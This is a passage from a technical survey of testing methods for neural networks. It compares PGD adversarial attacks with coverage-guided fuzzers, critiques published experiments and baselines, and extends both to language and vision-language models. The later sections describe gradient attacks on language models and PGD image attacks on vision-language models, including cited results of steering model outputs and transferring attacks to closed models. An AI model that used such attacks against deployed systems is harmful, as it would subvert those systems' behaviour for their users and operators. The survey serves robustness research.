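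Both experiments measure how much a network learns from failures. Someone who only wants to find failures needs to know how many a fuzzer finds per hour with and without coverage feedback, which neither experiment measures.

### Whether the failures differ in kind

Even if raising coverage doesn't help, coverage-guided tools might be worth running to find failures that PGD misses. One way to examine this is to train a network on the failures from one method and test it on those from the other. If the failures have a common cause, training on either kind should fix both.

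Yan and colleagues retrained one copy of each network on coverage-guided inputs and another with PGD training. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the network before retraining.

| Network | DeepHunter images: change after coverage-guided retraining | DeepHunter images: change after PGD training | Original images: change after PGD training | Accuracy under PGD after coverage-guided retraining | Accuracy under PGD after PGD training |
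|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | +2.4 | +3.4 | −1.1 | 0% | 19.2% |
| LeNet-4 | +2.3 | +1.1 | −1.7 | 0% | 9.6% |
| LeNet-5 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −2.0 | 0% | 30.5% |
| VGG-16 | −47.4 | −1.4 | −5.0 | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-20 | +1.4 | −1.7 | −5.0 | 0.1% | 36.6% |
| SADL-1 | +6.9 | −4.8 | −3.9 | 0% | 46.6% |
| SADL-2 | +5.9 | −4.8 | −6.1 | 0.1% | 44.6% |
| SADL-3 | +5.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 | 1.1% | 50.6% |

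VGG-16's coverage-guided retraining collapsed, leaving it with 10% accuracy on the original images, the same as guessing among ten classes. Its 10.0% under PGD therefore doesn't indicate robustness. Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the very large changes in DeepHunter's images.

Apart from VGG-16, no network retrained on coverage-guided inputs kept more than 1.1% accuracy under PGD. These networks learned to handle rotated or darkened images but remained as vulnerable as before to small changes chosen pixel by pixel.

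In the other direction, it is unclear whether PGD training helps with DeepHunter's images. It changed accuracy on them by between −5.2 and +3.4 points, and five of the eight networks got worse. But it also made every network less accurate on the original images, and a network that is worse at reading house numbers in general will also be worse at reading rotated ones. On six of the eight networks, the gap between accuracy on the original images and on DeepHunter's images shrank after PGD training. On VGG-16, for example, it fell from about 35 points to 32. PGD training may therefore have helped a little with DeepHunter's changes, while the overall loss of accuracy hid the benefit.

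Coverage-guided retraining also did little to correct failures on DeepHunter's own images. It raised accuracy on them by 1.1 to 6.9 points on the networks other than VGG-16, and PGD training did better on LeNet-1. These images were also much easier than the ones DeepHunter produced in the earlier success-rate experiment. The networks classified 57% to 90% of them correctly before any retraining, whereas most of the earlier images had fooled the same networks. The retraining test probably included transformed images that had never caused a failure.

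The PGD training of the MNIST networks was also weak. The trained networks were only 9.6 to 30.5% accurate under PGD, while Mądry and colleagues had reached 89.3% with the same perturbation limit. Some of the networks may have been too small for this training, since LeNet-1 has only about 3,200 weights. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 36.6% and 40.9%, which is closer to what others have achieved, and they make a fairer test.

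Yang and colleagues confirmed the main pattern on more networks. Accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell significantly after adversarial training with gradient attacks (p = 0.024). But this training also lowered accuracy on the original images (p = 0.002), so the same general loss of accuracy could explain the drop on DeepHunter's images.

Yang and colleagues then tested Yan and colleagues' explanation that the two methods alter images in different ways. If that were the reason, adversarial training should help more against the version of DeepHunter that changes only pixel values, brightness, contrast and noise than against the version that rotates and shifts images, but it didn't. They conclude that the two methods uncover different defects even when they use the same kind of transformation.

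That conclusion doesn't account for the size of the changes. Brightening a house-number photograph by a tenth of the pixel range changes most pixels by 0.1, while the budget for adversarial training on those photographs was 8/255, or about 0.03. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained to withstand changes of 0.03 to withstand one three times as large, whether or not the change is differentiable. Yang and colleagues give budgets for the gradient attacks but not for DeepHunter, so readers can't tell how many of its images fell within the range covered by training. The label "differentiable" also doesn't separate the groups cleanly. Blurring, for example, is differentiable because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours.

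In the person-detection experiments, detectors retrained on natural transformations improved by about 61% on attacked photographs, almost as much as the 64% for detectors retrained on attacked ones. This seems to contradict both studies, but the tests differed. Pavlitskaya and colleagues made the attacked photographs in advance, so the retrained detectors were probably tested on attacks aimed at the original detector, which are much easier to withstand than new attacks aimed at the retrained detectors. Yan and colleagues ran PGD directly on the networks that scored 0%. Retraining also added the original versions of the buggy photographs to the training data, so part of the improvement may come from having more photographs of crowds.

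PGD and DeepHunter find different failures, at least in the sense that hardening a network against the failures DeepHunter finds has no effect on those PGD finds. This is most likely because they search different regions. PGD stays within a small box around the seed, and most of the rotations and shifts DeepHunter applies fall outside it. This difference does not depend on coverage, since a fuzzer that applied the same transformations but ignored the coverage score would also search outside the box. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, failures that did not raise coverage were also about as useful for retraining as those that did.

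## Comparing a new testing method with the two baselines

A paper that proposes a testing method usually claims that it finds more failures than earlier methods, explores more of the network's behaviour, or does both. PGD is a natural opponent for the first claim, and neuron coverage for the second. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, divide existing methods along the same line, into attacks that raise the loss and coverage-guided tools that raise a coverage score. They picked PGD and neuron coverage as the typical examples. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who proposed neuron sensitivity.)

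PGD and neuron coverage also became standard baselines partly because they are easy to use. PGD takes about a dozen lines of code, neuron coverage requires little more than counting the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, and both have public implementations. The code released with *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* includes faster versions of many older coverage criteria. Researchers tend to reuse the same data and networks, so adding a baseline takes little work. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 64 used MNIST, 48 used CIFAR-10 and 50 used a LeNet.

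### What researchers usually measure

Guo and colleagues also recorded how researchers evaluate coverage-guided generators. One study can appear in several rows.

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Number or share of generated inputs, usually those that fail | 36 |
| Coverage that the new inputs reach | 29 |
| Effect of retraining on the new inputs | 19 |
| Validity of the inputs, judged by people | 18 |
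| Validity of the inputs, judged automatically | 18 |
| Diversity of the errors | 9 |
| Effect of the coverage guidance itself | 8 |
| Number of seeds that led to a failure | 3 |
| Effect of how the tester chose the seeds | 1 |

The two most common measures, coverage and the number of failures found, are also the easiest to misread. A generator built to raise coverage, such as DeepXplore, is expected to achieve higher coverage, and many of the failures it finds may be near-copies of one another. Only eight studies checked whether coverage guidance made a difference, although these tools all use it. Guo and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria and called for standard guidelines.

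### Setting up a fair comparison

1. Write down the claim and the number that will decide it before running anything. "Finds failures on more seeds than PGD at ε = 8/255 in the same computing time" can turn out to be false. "Tests more thoroughly" is too vague to fail.
2. Test the same trained networks with every method, and include an adversarially trained one, where attacks differ most.
3. Give every method the same correctly classified seeds. If the new method has its own way of choosing seeds, run all the methods on those seeds and again on randomly chosen ones.
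4. Apply the same test oracle and perturbation budget, and measure every change from the original seed. If the new method rotates or shifts images, no ℓ∞ budget treats it and PGD equally. In that case its main opponent should be a random search over the same rotations and shifts, with PGD's result reported separately.
5. Match the computing cost, including the time each method spends choosing seeds and calculating coverage.
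6. Put PGD through the checks described earlier for inflated robust accuracy, and spend as much effort tuning it as tuning the new method.
7. Add a random-search control that makes the same kinds of change, under the same limits and with the same number of tries, but chooses them at random.
8. Run the new method with coverage feedback switched off and everything else unchanged.
9. Repeat every run with different random numbers and report the spread.

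A random search control shows how much of the result comes from the allowed changes alone, since large rotations may fool a network however the tester picks them. A second control, the same method with coverage feedback switched off, shows how much the feedback adds.

### An invented example

Suppose a new fuzzer alters pixels within the same budget as PGD and uses coverage and the network's confidence to choose which images to alter further. All the numbers below are made up.

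| Method, on the same 1,000 seeds | Failures | Seeds with a failure | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fuzzer | 900 | 450 | 100,000 forward passes |
| New fuzzer, coverage feedback off | 880 | 440 | 100,000 forward passes |
| Random search | 400 | 250 | 100,000 forward passes |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 700 | 700 | 19,000 gradient evaluations |

The fuzzer finds more failures than PGD (900 to 700), but PGD finds failures on more seeds (700 to 450). The fuzzer finds two failures on each seed where it succeeds, while PGD stops at the first. If PGD ran ten starts on every seed and saved one failure from each successful start, it could report up to 7,000 failures on the same 700 seeds. The failure count therefore depends heavily on when each method stops. The number of failing seeds is a better measure of how many places a method can break the network. Several failures on one seed add information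 mainly if they differ, for example in the wrong label they produce.

The last column mixes forward passes with gradient evaluations, each of which requires both a forward and a backward pass. PGD took 10 steps on average for the 700 seeds where it succeeded and all 40 steps for the other 300, a total of 19,000 gradient evaluations. If the two passes take equally long, this is equivalent to 38,000 forward passes, well under half of what the fuzzer used. PGD could run another 31,000 gradient evaluations before matching the fuzzer's computation, and two more starts on each of the 300 failed seeds would need at most 24,000. PGD could therefore probably extend its lead with the same amount of computation as the fuzzer.

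Counting queries can also bias a comparison in PGD's favor. If each method may make 100 queries per seed and a gradient evaluation counts as one, PGD gets twice the computation. The relative running times of the forward and backward passes vary with the network and the software, so it is best to time both on the machine that runs the test.

A method that finds fewer failures than PGD may still be worth running alongside it. Suppose a tester runs PGD and a fuzzer on the same 1,000 seeds, and 350 fail under both, 350 only under PGD, 100 only under the fuzzer and 200 under neither. Together the two methods find failures from 800 seeds, 100 more than PGD alone. Before crediting the fuzzer with those 100, the tester should run PGD with the combined computing budget, since more restarts might have found some of them.

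The fuzzer beats the random search control by 200 seeds, so its search method does help. But it beats the control with coverage switched off by only 10 seeds, a difference that could easily disappear in a second run. A paper that reported only the first row and PGD's failure count could present the result as a success for coverage.

### RobOT and the value of a failure for retraining

*RobOT*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, appeared in 2021 and judges a test input by how much it improves the network's robustness after retraining. It uses a score called first-order loss (FOL), which estimates how far an input is from a peak of the loss. For a seed x, an altered input x′ and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the score is

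FOL(x′) = ε·‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x′, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes. FOL is how much more the loss would rise if the slopes stayed constant and the input moved to the allowed point that raises the loss most. At the toy network's seed, with slopes of −2 and 1 and ε = 0.2, FOL is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the same rise as in the linear estimate for FGSM. When FOL is zero, no small allowed step raises the loss, to a first approximation. For ℓ2 budgets, Wang and colleagues use ε times the length of the gradient. This omits the second term, so the score can stay high even where the loss peaks on the edge of the budget.

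Their fuzzer, FOL-Fuzz, follows a gradient that lowers the network's confidence in its original answer and raises FOL. It keeps inputs whose FOL is either rising or almost zero, which gives a mixture of weak and strong failures. Wang and colleagues ran it against Adapt, the coverage-guided tool that learns which neurons to push, for equal lengths of time. They set Adapt's activation threshold to 0.5 and gave it 10 seconds per seed, or 20 on CIFAR-10. These are averages over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10:

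| Running time | Failures, FOL-Fuzz | Failures, Adapt | Robustness gain, FOL-Fuzz | Robustness gain, Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.3% | 16.0% |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1% | 34.2% |

Adapt found more failures every time, but retraining on them helped less. Wang and colleagues explain that Adapt tends to generate many test inputs around the same seed, which is another reason to distrust raw counts. The difference in retraining gains varied a lot between datasets. After 20 minutes, the gains were 69.0% against 27.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 40.0% against 34.5% on SVHN.

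Equal running time makes this a better comparison than most, but the measure of robustness favours FOL-Fuzz. It is the network's accuracy on 20,000 attacked images, half from FGSM and half from PGD. Both attacks work by increasing the loss, and FOL measures how close that process is to converging, so FOL-Fuzz, unlike Adapt, was training the network for something close to the final test. The 20,000 images also seem to have been a fixed set. New attacks on the retrained networks, like those Yan and colleagues ran, would have been a harder test.

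The experiments used 10-step PGD to generate images for retraining and for measuring robustness, but did not run it against FOL-Fuzz under a time limit. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, each PGD step was a sixth the size of the single FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM step was 0.01, about a third of the usual budget of 8/255. To find out whether FOL-Fuzz is worth using instead of PGD, a tester would have to run both for 20 minutes, retrain a network on each set of failures, and attack both networks again.

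In the one test that favoured coverage-guided tools, Wang and colleagues took networks retrained on FGSM and PGD images and measured their accuracy on inputs from three such tools. Accuracy was lower than on attacked images by an average of 19 points for DeepXplore, 26 for DLFuzz and 23 for Adapt. They concluded that retraining on attacks alone is not enough. Every comparison based on retraining should also test each network on inputs from the method it was not retrained on, because a network usually does best on the kind of failure used to retrain it.

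### Failures on likely, natural-looking inputs

PGD treats all seeds alike and looks for the highest loss around each. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on failures that hardly ever occur in use. They define a network's global robustness as

R = Σ p(region)·r(region), summed over the regions around possible inputs

where p is the probability that an input in use falls in the region, and r is the share of inputs there that the network gets right, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose 3% of inputs fall in one region, where the network errs 1% of the time, and 0.1% fall in another, where it errs 20% of the time. The first region causes 3 errors per 10,000 inputs and the second causes 2. Fixing the first is therefore worth more, even though failures are much easier to find in the second.

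This reasoning suits a system that receives ordinary inputs. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish security testing from functional testing, where behaviour on ordinary and borderline inputs matters at least as much as behaviour under attack. An attacker chooses the input, so the low probability of it occurring naturally offers no protection. The argument also assumes that the training data resemble the inputs the system will receive, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

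In its first stage, hierarchical distribution-aware testing (HDA) compresses the training images into a small number of features and estimates how common each combination is. It then picks seeds that are both common and likely to have failures nearby. In the second stage, it searches around each seed with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of altered images and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best. It first looks for images that produce wrong outputs. Once it has enough, it also favours images that differ little from the seed.

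Huang and colleagues tested PGD, coverage-guided testing with neuron coverage, and HDA on two sets of 100 seeds, one random and one chosen by HDA's rule. The table gives the share of generated inputs that failed.

| Method | Seeds | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Random | 42.2% | 100% | 95.1% | 100% | 98.9% |
| HDA | Random | 20.8% | 99.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
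| Coverage-guided | Random | 0.02% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| PGD | Chosen | 78.5% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| HDA | Chosen | 67.6% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage-guided | Chosen | 3.0% | 48.5% | 13.8% | 44.9% | 28.6% |

PGD and coverage-guided testing normally start from random seeds, while HDA chooses its own. On MNIST, HDA scores 67.6% and PGD 42.2% when each uses its usual seeds, but PGD scores higher when both start from the same seeds, whether random or chosen by HDA. Huang and colleagues tested all six combinations of method and seed type, and their results show that the seeds account for HDA's apparent lead and that PGD also benefits from better seeds.

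Coverage stayed between 91% and 99% and had little relation to failures. Switching from random to chosen seeds at least tripled the share of failures on all five data sets, while coverage fell slightly on each.

HDA's clearest advantage is in how its images look. Huang and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. On random CIFAR-10 seeds, HDA scored 62.6 and PGD 96.1. But nothing in PGD favours changes smaller than the budget allows. A fairer baseline would move each PGD failure back towards its seed for as long as the output stayed wrong, or use an attack that searches for the smallest successful change.

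HDA is much slower than PGD. It needed between 62 and 709 seconds, while PGD needed between 0.03 and 10 and coverage-guided testing between 81 and 6,678. HDA's slowness may be acceptable to a tester who cannot obtain gradients. A tester with gradients could instead run PGD on many more seeds in the same time and then keep only the failures on common inputs.

Huang and colleagues also compared HDA with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks. HDA's failure rates were between 37% and 97%, and AutoAttack's were between 5% and 51%. According to the reported probabilities, HDA used its own seeds here, but the attacks did not use them. Since those seeds alone nearly doubled PGD's success on MNIST in the earlier experiment, this result can't show that HDA searches better than AutoAttack.

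The retraining comparison has the same problem as RobOT's, but this time it favours HDA. The test consisted of new failures on likely, natural-looking images, the kind HDA is designed to produce. After fine-tuning on 500 inputs, an MNIST network scored 89.7% with inputs from HDA, 46.3% with inputs from PGD and 36.7% with coverage-guided inputs. With 50,000 inputs, the scores were 99.1%, 90.5% and 71.1%.

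Natural-looking images can still have the wrong label. Huang and colleagues compared HDA with a method that draws images from a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in its training data. That method's images on MNIST were on average 0.558 away from their seeds, compared with 0.076 for HDA. One image labeled 7 looked like a 1. If such images counted as failures, the method could score higher by changing the digit.

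### NeuraL Coverage and its critics

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), whose conference paper appeared in 2023, is a new coverage criterion, so its main opponents are older criteria. It avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the outputs of a layer vary and how strongly they vary together. For a network whose layer l has m_l neurons, the score is

NLC = Σ (1/m_l²)·Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The inner sum runs over all pairs of neurons in the layer and the outer sum over the layers. The covariance cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is large if the activations of the two neurons rise and fall together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

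*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* reports a fuzzing experiment with 1,000 seeds and two ResNet50 networks. In each round the fuzzer tried up to 50 changes to an image, such as rotation, blur or a different visual style. It kept the first result that passed a validity check and raised coverage. A run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10: failures among images kept | ImageNet: failures among images kept | ImageNet: different wrong answers |
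|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 | 595 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 | 672 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 |
| Top-50 neuron patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 | 711 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 | 732 |

NLC did best on both data sets, and the study includes a random control, which many other studies lack. But besides not using coverage, the random fuzzer skipped the validity check and accepted the first change it tried, while the guided fuzzers could try up to 50. A control that applied the validity check and then kept a random valid image would isolate the effect of NLC.

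The missing check probably explains most of the difference in image quality. On ImageNet, NLC's images had an FID of 98.9 and random ones 131.9, but every guided fuzzer that kept thousands of images scored between 98.9 and 102.8, whichever criterion it used. The check also compares an image with the one it came from, which may itself have been altered, so changes can build up over several rounds and make the seed's label less reliable.

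PGD supplied images for comparing the criteria in this study, so again it was not a competing method. The reasoning was that a set full of failures should score higher than ordinary test images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, PGD images raised NLC by 22.9 above its value on the training data, and test images raised it by 1.0. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 1.43 points with PGD images and 2.15 points with test images.

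The study then tested whether the criteria respond to failures or just to the traces an attack leaves in an image. It attacked 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers and compared their coverage with that of all 10,000 test images. With the C&W attack, neuron boundary coverage was higher for the attacked images in every case, although they contained no new failures. NLC was lower for them every time.

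Kim and colleagues published a critical review of NLC in January 2026. They accept the fuzzing experiment as properly designed, which seems generous given its random control. They object to the score itself and to the comparisons between test sets.

A coverage score should never fall when the tester adds an input, but variance can. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two inputs, its variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring any input that would reduce the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the inputs. If the inputs that produce 10 and −10 come first, NLC ignores the other two and the score stays at 100. If the inputs that produce 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5.

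Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times to see how much their order matters. The lowest score was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.5% and 10.4% below on ImageNet. Variation of this size could reverse a close comparison between two test sets, but not a difference as large as 22.9 against 1.0.

They also found that a network's last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score mostly reflects that layer, though it is meant to describe all of them. NLC has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues agree that it could still be useful for steering a generator, which doesn't require a maximum.

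Their other main objection is to the assumed rankings of test sets. The NLC study treated 10,000 real images as more diverse than any number of noisy copies of 100 images, and assumed that a good criterion would rank them that way. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how one measures it. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the diversity of the full CIFAR-10 test set when diversity was measured by the spread of neuron outputs.

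They also challenged the assumption that attacked images are weak tests when the attack leaves the network's answer unchanged. They made 101 faulty versions of a network by imitating developers' mistakes. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and the attacked images exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the attacked images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

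Kim and colleagues suggest comparing criteria on a series of growing test sets, each containing the one before, since adding inputs can't make a test set weaker. They also recommend measuring how well a criterion guides a test generator towards failures, and including real or artificial faults as well as adversarial ones.

### Baselines that are too easy to beat

A badly tuned PGD baseline can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. On the ordinary MNIST network in the HDA study, the failure rate was 42.2% with PGD, 67.6% with HDA and 78.7% with AutoAttack. AutoAttack found more failures than HDA even without HDA's choice of seeds, so a better attack could have found many of the failures that PGD missed. Comparing HDA with PGD alone would make HDA look like the stronger search.

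The same study contains other signs of trouble with PGD. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, FGSM's failure rate was 3.3% and PGD's was 1.4%. The gap is about as large as the variation between runs, but a higher failure rate for FGSM than for PGD is one of the warning signs listed earlier. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks had the same failure rate and the same FID to three decimal places. Either PGD was behaving like a single-step attack or someone copied an entry. In both cases the tester should rerun PGD before comparing anything with it.

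When a new method and PGD perform similarly, the number of PGD restarts alone can determine which does better. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a new method that left a robust accuracy of 91% would beat 40-step PGD with one start but lose to 40-step PGD with 20 starts.

Neuron coverage is too easy to beat as a baseline when it saturates. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* reports that the CIFAR-10 training images alone reach 100% coverage on a ResNet with a threshold of 0.2. A fuzzer that starts from that score cannot find an image that raises it. If the study counts only the images that the fuzzer keeps, it will record no failures for the baseline, even if the fuzzer found many.

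The NLC failure counts depend partly on how many images each fuzzer kept. On CIFAR-10, NLC found eight times as many failures as neuron coverage (8,716 against 1,063), but the fuzzer guided by neuron coverage kept only 1,817 images. Of the images kept, 87% failed with NLC and 59% with neuron coverage, a much smaller lead. With k-multisection coverage, the fuzzer kept no images and scored zero. It probably discarded many failures, since nearly half of the randomly changed images fooled the same network. Counting every failure among the images tried, as DeepHunter does, removes this distortion.

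Slow code can also put a coverage baseline at a disadvantage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* reports that tests guided by the older criteria spent more than 80% of their time calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculation as matrix operations made it over 100 times faster. In a comparison with a fixed time limit, a baseline running the old code would test far fewer images than it could with the faster code, and readers would wrongly credit the new method with the difference.

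## Applying the baselines to language and vision-language models

Most of the experiments so far involved image classifiers. PGD needs major changes to work on text, but hardly any to work on the images that vision-language models accept alongside text. Neuron coverage works on both language and vision-language models once the tester decides what counts as a neuron.

### Small steps between words

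A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. PGD could take a small step from an embedding, but the result would almost never be the embedding of another token, so no typed text would produce it.

In text, the size of a perturbation is also a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A budget on the number of changed tokens, the text version of the ℓ0 distance, therefore limits the size of an edit but doesn't justify copying the seed's label to the edited text.

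Gradient attacks deal with the first problem by relaxing the tokens, which means letting each position in the text hold a weighted mixture of tokens. The weights π₁ to π_V, one for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, are never negative and sum to 1. The model receives

e(π) = π₁·e(1) + … + π_V·e(V)

where e(j) is the embedding of token j. The weights vary continuously, so an attack can follow their gradient. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) applies PGD to these weights, with a projection that makes them valid again after each step. The attack must finally turn the mixtures back into text, either by taking the token with the largest weight at each position or by drawing tokens at random according to the weights. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reuses this form of PGD and also allows for the fact that text can split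 into different tokens when the model reads it back.

A failure found on a mixture of token embeddings can disappear when the mixture is converted to real tokens. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, 0 for one token and 1 for another, and a model erred only between 0.4 and 0.6. An equal mixture would cause an error, but neither token would on its own. Only wrong outputs on real text should count as failures, so a success rate measured on mixtures can be too high.

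Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities and draw texts until the model misclassifies one or the attempts run out. Their loss includes penalties for clumsy wording and for departing from the seed's meaning. The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 95.1% to 2.5% on sorting news articles by topic. However, the penalties set no hard limit, and the attack can still change the meaning if doing so raises the rest of the loss enough, so the 2.5% is not a robust accuracy at any fixed budget.

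*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) does set a budget, which limits the number of tokens the attack may replace. The attack picks substitutes from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability at that position. On film reviews, it succeeded 93.5% of the time against an ordinary BERT and 81.8% against one trained to resist an older attack, TextFooler. TextFooler's success rate on the same two models fell from 82.8% to 43.6%. A tester who ran only TextFooler would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the training, as would one who tested a PGD-trained classifier only with PGD.

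### Judging free-form answers

A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so the test oracle has to accept rewordings and still reject errors. For a classifier, the oracle only has to check whether the output matches the label.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, asked models questions about photographs and compared the answers with a list of human ones. After standardising punctuation and capital letters, they counted an answer as correct if it matched a human answer, contained one, or was part of one. This rule sensibly accepts "a red bus" for "bus". But if the comparison works letter by letter, it also accepts "I do not know" for "no", because "not" contains "no". It rejects "couch" if everyone wrote "sofa". Under a strict rule, an attack can appear to succeed by changing only the wording of a correct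 answer, while a lenient rule hides real failures by counting wrong answers as correct.

It is even harder to judge whether a translation or summary has failed. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by the drop in BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. But rewording a translation well can lower its BLEU score much more than dropping the word "not". You also can't tell from an average drop how many outputs are wrong.

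### PGD on the image input

The image input of a vision-language model is continuous, unlike text tokens, so PGD can use the same update as before, with the question held fixed. A suitable loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer, where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the image, the question and the earlier answer tokens. Back-propagation through the language model and the image encoder gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. The ℓ∞ budget still limits how much each pixel can change, but whether a change preserves the correct answer depends on the question. A change that leaves a bus recognisable might still alter a faint number on its side.

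In an experiment published in December 2025, Fox and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B, which passes image features to its language model through a simple projection layer, and Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses extra attention layers instead. They tested the models on 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs. PGD took 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget.

| Budget ε | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA loss, points | Llama accuracy | Llama loss, points |
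|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

The run at 255/255 used a different sample, on which Llama scored 41.6% before the attack. Llama's largest loss was 10.4 points, at 4/255.

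Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more robust model in this setup because it lost fewer points at large budgets. The table is better evidence that the attack was weak. At a budget of 255/255, PGD is free to replace the photograph with any other picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without the image, and asking them with a blank image would show how many. But an attack that fully controls the image should be able to push most of those guesses towards a wrong answer too.

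Llama's losses don't grow with the budget, which is another of the warning signs listed earlier. With 500 questions, chance can move an accuracy by about four points, which may explain some of the ups and downs but hardly the lack of an upward trend.

One possible cause is the loss, which in the update rule that Fox and colleagues give depends on the image and the question but not on a correct answer. If the code works the same way, the attack may have been raising a loss that has little to do with answering correctly. They also ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero and could have removed part of the gradient. Rerunning the attack with a loss on the correct answer would test the first explanation, and counting zeros in the gradient would test the second.

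Another problem is that Llama started at only 42.8% accuracy, so it had fewer points to lose. Meta, its developer, reports 75.2% on the full data set, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompt format or image processing lowered the score. At 8/255, the perturbation budget testers use most, Llama's accuracy fell by 23% of its starting value and LLaVA's by 10%, so LLaVA was more robust by that measure.

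Earlier attacks that Fox and colleagues describe did much more damage. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein controlled the captions of another open model, OpenFlamingo, with changes of only 1/255. Another attack that year, based on PGD, made a version of LLaVA produce behaviours the attacker chose more than 80% of the time, with budgets between 1/255 and 64/255. These results make it unlikely that LLaVA's 51.4% reflects real robustness.

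All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. PGD also needs the weights, so outside testers can't run it directly on a closed model. They can attack an open model and try the resulting images on the closed one. In 2023 this worked 45% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4V and 22% on Google's Bard. A low success rate with images made on another model is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack never used the closed model's gradients.

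### Counting neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The values inside the feed-forward layer are the closest match to ordinary neurons, because each is a weighted sum passed through an activation function.

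Ren and colleagues count those values as neurons, along with the final outputs of the feed-forward layer and the outputs of the attention layer before and after it combines its parallel parts. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which attention uses to decide how much each token influences the others. Most of the outputs added by this broad definition have no activation function that could switch them off, so a threshold of 0 only separates positive values from negative ones.

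Each neuron also produces an output at every token position. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 on a text of four tokens, and the threshold is 0.25. The neuron is activated if the tester uses the average (0.3) or the maximum (0.9), but not if the tester uses only the last token (0). Ren and colleagues use the average, as some studies of image networks do for feature maps. Averaging keeps long texts from having more chances to activate a neuron, but it can hide a strong response to a single word.

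Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured coverage at the last token of the user's query. In the models they tested, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole query. They also measured coverage as the models wrote their answers. On the three larger models, coverage differed less between kinds of query as the answers got longer. Stopping at the end of the query therefore saves computing time without losing useful information, at least for telling those queries apart.

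Testers still have to choose a threshold for each model. Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for the smallest of their four models and 50 for the largest because typical neuron outputs differed so much in size between models. The resulting scores therefore can't be used to compare how thoroughly the models were tested.

Plain neuron coverage remains cheap on models of this size. The criteria that became too costly fall into several groups:

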